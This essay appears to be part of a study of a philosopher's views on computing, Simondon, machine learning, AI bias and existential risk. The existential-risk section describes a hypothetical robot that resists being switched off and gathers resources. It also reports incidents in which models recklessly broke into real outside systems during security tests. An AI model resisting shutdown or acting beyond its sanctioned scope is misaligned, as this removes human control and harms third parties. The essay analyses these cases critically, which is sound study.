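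"Encoding" is harder. According to *Computational Reflections*, it takes an act of "external interpretation" to distinguish one program running on different data from different programs running on the same data, because the bits alone don't determine which is happening. Blanco agrees about the bits, but he would answer that an interpreter creates a causal link between code and behaviour that exists whether or not anyone is watching. But a causal link may not be enough for encoding, since a key causes a lock to open and few people would say that it encodes the opening.

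### Simondon and the technical object

Gilbert Simondon published his main book on technical objects in 1958, when computers were rare. He wanted philosophers to study how machines work, while most people saw machines only as useful tools or threats. Blanco keeps this method and Simondon's idea that a machine improves by gaining a "margin of indeterminacy" that leaves it open to outside information, rather than by becoming more automatic. Programmable machines fit this idea well because a computer can do very many things and a program narrows down which ones it does. Blanco suggests that the interpreter, which connects a text to an operation, could help develop the general science of operations that Simondon hoped for.

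Blanco departs from Simondon over how to classify technical things. Simondon distinguished elements, such as tools and components, from individuals, such as complete machines, and ensembles, such as workshops. Coline Ferrarato and Bernhard Rieder have looked for the same three levels in software. Ferrarato treats functions as the elements, Rieder treats algorithmic techniques as the elements, and both treat programs as the individuals. Blanco doubts that the parts of software can be assigned to fixed levels. Rieder's first example of an element is recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller case. Recursion can be a component of a program, but it can also be the way someone organises the whole program, and a person who only uses a sorting routine needn't know whether it is recursive. Blanco proposes thinking about technical environments instead of separate objects.

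The other departure concerns concretization, Simondon's term for the process in which a device's parts take on several functions at once. The fins of an engine, for example, both cool the cylinder and strengthen it. Good programmers usually do the opposite, giving each function its own module so that they can understand it and find mistakes. Blanco suggests that in software, the program that best separates its functions would be the more concrete one. This reverses Simondon's meaning, since Simondon called a device with one function per part "abstract". Blanco acknowledges that the criteria may differ and leaves the theory for later work. His chapter with García may contain a better example of concretization in the original sense. As Hopper's team made the Mark I's programs faster, the programs became more complex and harder to understand.

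## What does he say about artificial intelligence and its dangers?

Blanco thinks critics of AI often blame algorithms in general for faults that belong to one kind of program, or to the way companies use it. He argued this in *Cognición computacional*, published in July 2024, and in his Río Cuarto lecture that year. He also predicted that AI would never do certain things, and by the end of 2026 one of those predictions had clearly failed.

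### A different name

In *Cognición computacional*, Blanco takes the term "computational cognition" from William Rapaport, a philosopher of computer science who finds both words in "artificial intelligence" confusing. Nobody has a precise definition of intelligence, and the field's founders avoided giving one. Marvin Minsky, for example, described AI in 1968 as the science of making programs that solve problems people would need intelligence to solve. Rapaport prefers "cognition" because it covers language, memory, perception and planning as well as problem solving. "Artificial" suggests something fake, so he would replace it with "synthetic" or, more exactly, "computational". Blanco adds, following the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, that human intelligence is artificial too, since it depends on external supports such as language.

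The new name has its own problem, because Rapaport also lists consciousness and emotions as parts of cognition, and Blanco denies that current AI has human emotions. Blanco could answer that a system can count as cognitive without having everything on the list, but someone could defend the word "intelligence" in the same way.

Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) popularised the claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. The Córdoba newspaper La Voz used it as the headline of an interview with another author, *La inteligencia artificial no es inteligente ni es artificial*. Crawford says AI isn't artificial because it is embodied and material. Others add that it depends on badly paid people who label the training data. Blanco accepts these facts, and in the lecture he mentioned the thousands of people, mostly in Kenya, who corrected ChatGPT's behaviour. But he argues that human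 work on physical materials is what makes a thing artificial. In the talk that Blanco and Ruiz published, he noted that the Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work".

Crawford says AI isn't intelligent because it shows no autonomy, rationality or discernment without extensive training. Blanco considers this true of current systems but obvious. He notices that people repeat it with some relief, and he suspects they assume human intelligence is the standard for every other kind. He prefers Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. The need for training is a weak objection, since people need years of it too. But his reply doesn't answer Crawford's concern about labour, which doesn't depend on the claim that AI isn't intelligent.

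### Three levels

Blanco distinguishes three levels of claims about AI. The most general covers all computing systems, with the features he takes from Turing, such as programmability. The next is machine learning. The most specific is the computational assemblage, John Johnston's term for a computing mechanism together with the ideas and discourse that give it meaning.

Machine learning is a way of making programs. A programmer can write a spam filter by hand by listing rules. With machine learning, a training program takes many messages that people have already sorted and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the filter sorts most of them as people did. The resulting filter is a statistical classifier, which estimates whether a new message resembles the old spam. The training program is a metaprogram because its output is another program.

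Blanco describes a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as a classifier paired with a generator that produces text the classifier accepts. That description fits some image generators better. A language model is usually a single network that assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The system picks one and repeats the process. Blanco is right that chance plays a part, and he concludes that it makes no sense to say that such a model lies or "hallucinates". He still thinks its output is good evidence of what people have said and written about a subject, whether or not it is true.

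The third level matters most for politics. Suppose a bank's staff used to refuse loans to people from certain districts, and the bank trains a program on those decisions. The program will probably refuse those people too. The bias comes from the bank's records and from its decision to rely on them. It isn't a property of programs in general, since one that calculates interest has no such bias. It isn't quite a property of machine learning either, because the same method could give a fairer result with other data.

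Blanco says that attributing the faults of some learned programs to all algorithms is a "fallacy of composition". The more common name in logic textbooks is hasty generalisation, since composition is a mistake about a whole and its parts, but the mistake he describes is real. The word "algorithm" contributes to it, because in computer science it means an exact step-by-step method, while in public debate it usually means a learned classifier. Blanco and Ilcic had already complained of confusion about the word in *Algoritmos y modelización* (2022), the outline of a course they taught together.

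His main example is "algorithmic governmentality", a phrase that Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns introduced in 2013 for governing people through automated data collection and profiling. Blanco finds the concept useful but the word "algorithmic" too general. He writes that, to be precise, they should have said "governmentality based on machine learning in the Capitalocene" (a name for the present era that blames capitalism for its condition). He admits that their phrase is more memorable.

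His replacement is too narrow, however. Through its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients without using machine learning. The scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights, a calculation any clerk could do. The case supports his view that harm depends on how an institution uses a program, but it also shows that an institution can govern people badly with an old-fashioned algorithm.

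In the lecture, Blanco explained why he insists on the distinction. If bias belonged to algorithms as such, people could only accept or reject them, whereas if it belongs to particular assemblages, people can build different ones. He therefore rejects the claim, which he often hears in political theory, that computers are inherently right-wing or favour neoliberalism. Large companies use their position to develop technology that strengthens it, but he regards this as an accident of history.

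### Programs without reasons

Blanco also objects to machine learning itself, because training produces a program but no argument that it solves the problem. He thinks a programmer should supply both a working program and good arguments that it solves the problem, as his own students had to do. What the program has learned from the data is spread across its weights, where even the people who built the system can't recognise it.

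He draws on the Swedish computer scientist Lars-Erik Janlert, who in 2008 questioned whether such systems are programs at all. Janlert expects a program to cause a process, describe that process, and come with reasons for trusting it. The segment program from Blanco's course does all three, since a computer can run it, a person can read it and its derivation proves it correct. A network that recognises handwritten digits also causes a process, but its description is millions of numbers. People usually trust it because it did well on test images, which is evidence about those images and others like them. Janlert calls this "dark programming".

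Blanco described the same problem to La Voz for its article on streaming platforms. A programmer at Netflix doesn't know why people who liked one series will like another. The system finds that a user's behaviour resembles that of, say, ten thousand other profiles, which gives a correlation without a reason. Someone may discover the reason later, but it isn't obvious. This opacity also makes it easier for biases in the human data to enter unnoticed.

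The contrast with ordinary software is less sharp than he makes it. Companies prove very few of their programs correct and rely mostly on tests, as they do with learned models. But ordinary code makes a proof possible, because each instruction has an exact meaning that people can reason about.

### The predictions of 2024

In *Cognición computacional*, Blanco predicted that, without some new conceptual leap, generative systems would never produce great novelties and were unlikely to improve themselves. He left open the possibility that a different kind of program might improve itself, as Turing had supposed in 1947.

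The first prediction failed in November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. That month Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

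VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d they are:

```
determinant = a·d − b·c
permanent   = a·d + b·c
```

In larger grids, the determinant and the permanent both combine one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. The number of products grows very quickly, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut. The new theorem proves that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it, for now, "the most important computational complexity result of the year".

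Blanco inferred too much from the word "probable". He reasoned that a model produces probable text and that an interesting new program is literally improbable. But a line can be a likely continuation of the lines before it without resembling anything in the training data, and a long series of likely steps can produce something new. He and Berti had relied on a similar point in their answer to Lovelace's objection.

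Blanco could reply that his prediction assumed no conceptual leap. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding them for answers that pass some check. But reinforcement learning is decades old, and the models are still networks whose weights people cannot read. If this use of reinforcement learning counts as a conceptual leap, he could use the condition to excuse almost any failure of the prediction.

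The prediction about self-improvement looks weaker than it did. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, although people still direct the work. Blanco argued that a learned model has no comprehensible code to improve. But by his own account, a training program produces the model, and people write training programs in ordinary code. An AI can help build a better successor by rewriting that code, even if it can't interpret its own weights.

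His claim about truth is better supported. He wrote that language models have no "intrinsic" criterion for separating their true statements from their false ones, and the proofs of 2026 rely on an external criterion. Aaronson reported that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a proof checker. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language. Lean's small core program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, so nobody needs to trust the model that found the proof.

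This supplies the justification that Blanco found missing, but only for the output, and the model remains as opaque as before. The method also works for software. A model could write the segment program together with a proof that it meets its specification, which is close to what he asked of first-year students. People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. His criticism still applies to systems that predict "a series you will enjoy" or detect "a suspicious payment", because the method requires an exact statement and nobody has one for those phrases.

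In the lecture, Blanco took pleasure in a failed prediction by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in 1999 that the Internet wouldn't work because no catalogue could keep up with the growth in pages. After Google introduced PageRank, which ranks pages by the links to them from other pages, Dreyfus explained in the 2009 edition of his book why the Internet did work. No similar revision by Blanco has turned up, nor any other statement by him about AI from 2025 or 2026, though he may well have made one. His faculty hosted a forum on AI and public policy in November 2026, which the politician Sergio Massa attended. Perfil's *Massa en Córdoba* (2026) doesn't mention Blanco, but it names only some of the participants.

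### Existential risk

Blanco declines to discuss whether AI might wipe out humanity. He summarises the fear as that of an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over the world, perhaps sooner than expected because it improves itself. He thinks the fear rests on mistaken assumptions. Computational cognition needn't resemble human cognition, current AI has no human desires or emotions, and he sees no reason why it should have any.

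The usual argument for the risk doesn't require desires, however. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will take your queen if that leads to checkmate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Preventing anyone from switching it off would help it complete the task, since it can't fetch anything when it is off. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system might do both without being told to. According to this argument, the danger arises when a system is good at finding means to an end, that end conflicts with what people want, and they can't stop the system in time. Human emotions would be desirable in such a system if they included sympathy.

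Blanco could answer that "goal" is another word borrowed from human psychology, and that a text generator only continues texts. This answer was stronger in 2024, before companies widely used models as agents for long tasks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

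These incidents count against Blanco's reason for dismissing the question, because the models entered real outside systems just by pursuing an assigned task. They are much weaker evidence of a danger to humanity. People had told the models to hack and misinformed them about the target, and Anthropic criticized the models for pursuing a task recklessly, which is far from trying to take over.

His calm is also hard to reconcile with his argument in the lecture, against Lucas and Penrose, that the steady development of algorithms seems to indicate that they will eventually exceed every human mental process. He added that agency is moving more and more to non-human entities. This doesn't strictly contradict his position, since a different algorithm might exceed people at each task without any single system exceeding them at all tasks, and ability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. But many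 sceptics about the risk doubt that machines will ever be so capable, and Blanco can't use that defence. If machines come to surpass people at planning and persuasion, their goals will matter a great deal.

He would probably reply that it is wrong to picture people on one side and AI on the other. Following the philosopher Mark Hansen, he holds that thought and perception have always been distributed between people and their tools. Neither people nor machines are fully autonomous, and he wants to improve the connections between them. This aim is reasonable, but it assumes people will keep enough control to choose the connections.

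### What worries him instead

Blanco began the lecture with examples from elections. In Ecuador in 2023, a doctored video showed the presidential candidate Luisa González proposing to decriminalise fentanyl for personal use. Journalists published the original beside the fake, but the comments, some perhaps from bots, still rejected the correction. In India, a party used invented statements by Bollywood stars, and a recreation of a politician who had died in 2018 introduced his party's new leader. In the United States, an automated call in Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote. In Uruguay, a television programme invited the candidate Yamandú Orsi to a debate. When he declined, it used an AI avatar of him and admitted this only at the end.

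Blanco and Ruiz also mention a use of artificial intelligence that he admired. At a mass rally in India, people with an earpiece could hear a speech in whichever of the country's 22 official languages they preferred.

Blanco also worries about the amount of information people produce. He cited estimates that humanity had produced about 12 exabytes by the early 1990s (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes) and now produces 463 every day. These figures measure storage, and he admitted that he wasn't sure what information is. He used them to introduce the philosopher Daniel Dennett's fear that there are too few minds to hold all the ideas competing for them. Either people are overwhelmed and groups no longer share a basic culture, or people adapt and become very different from how they are today. Blanco thinks both may be happening.

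He also thinks the way people use AI now encourages repetitive behaviour and weakens the attention that new ideas need. He finds this ironic, since computing began with the hope of freeing the mind from repetitive work. He told La Voz that nobody knows what Netflix does with the personal data it collects. European law protects people better than Argentine or US law, but he considers all these laws inadequate because technology moves too fast. He sees the dispute as more cultural than legal, and wants people to develop better ways of using data.

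Blanco proposes two compatible courses. One is to improve what people do with existing technology, by combining free software and other free technologies with more transparent systems and progressive political values. He tells Argentina's popular movements that they can't set "real" politics in the streets against politics online, because digital systems are now part of the streets. He says they need to understand these systems and design their own.

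The other course is to find a new basis for AI. Blanco takes the idea of coevolution from the engineer Edward Ashford Lee, who describes people and machines as developing together and changing each other. Blanco wants systems that aren't opaque, that can access their own code, and that let people and machines reshape their shared environment from within. This might mean rebuilding many current systems on more transparent and reliable technology, and he would accept slower development as a result.

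Blanco agrees with people who worry about existential risk on more than his dismissal suggests, since they also ask for transparency and a slower pace. They would be much less comfortable with machines that can access their own code. Such access could make a system easier to inspect, but it could also remove the obstacle he thought made self-improvement unlikely.
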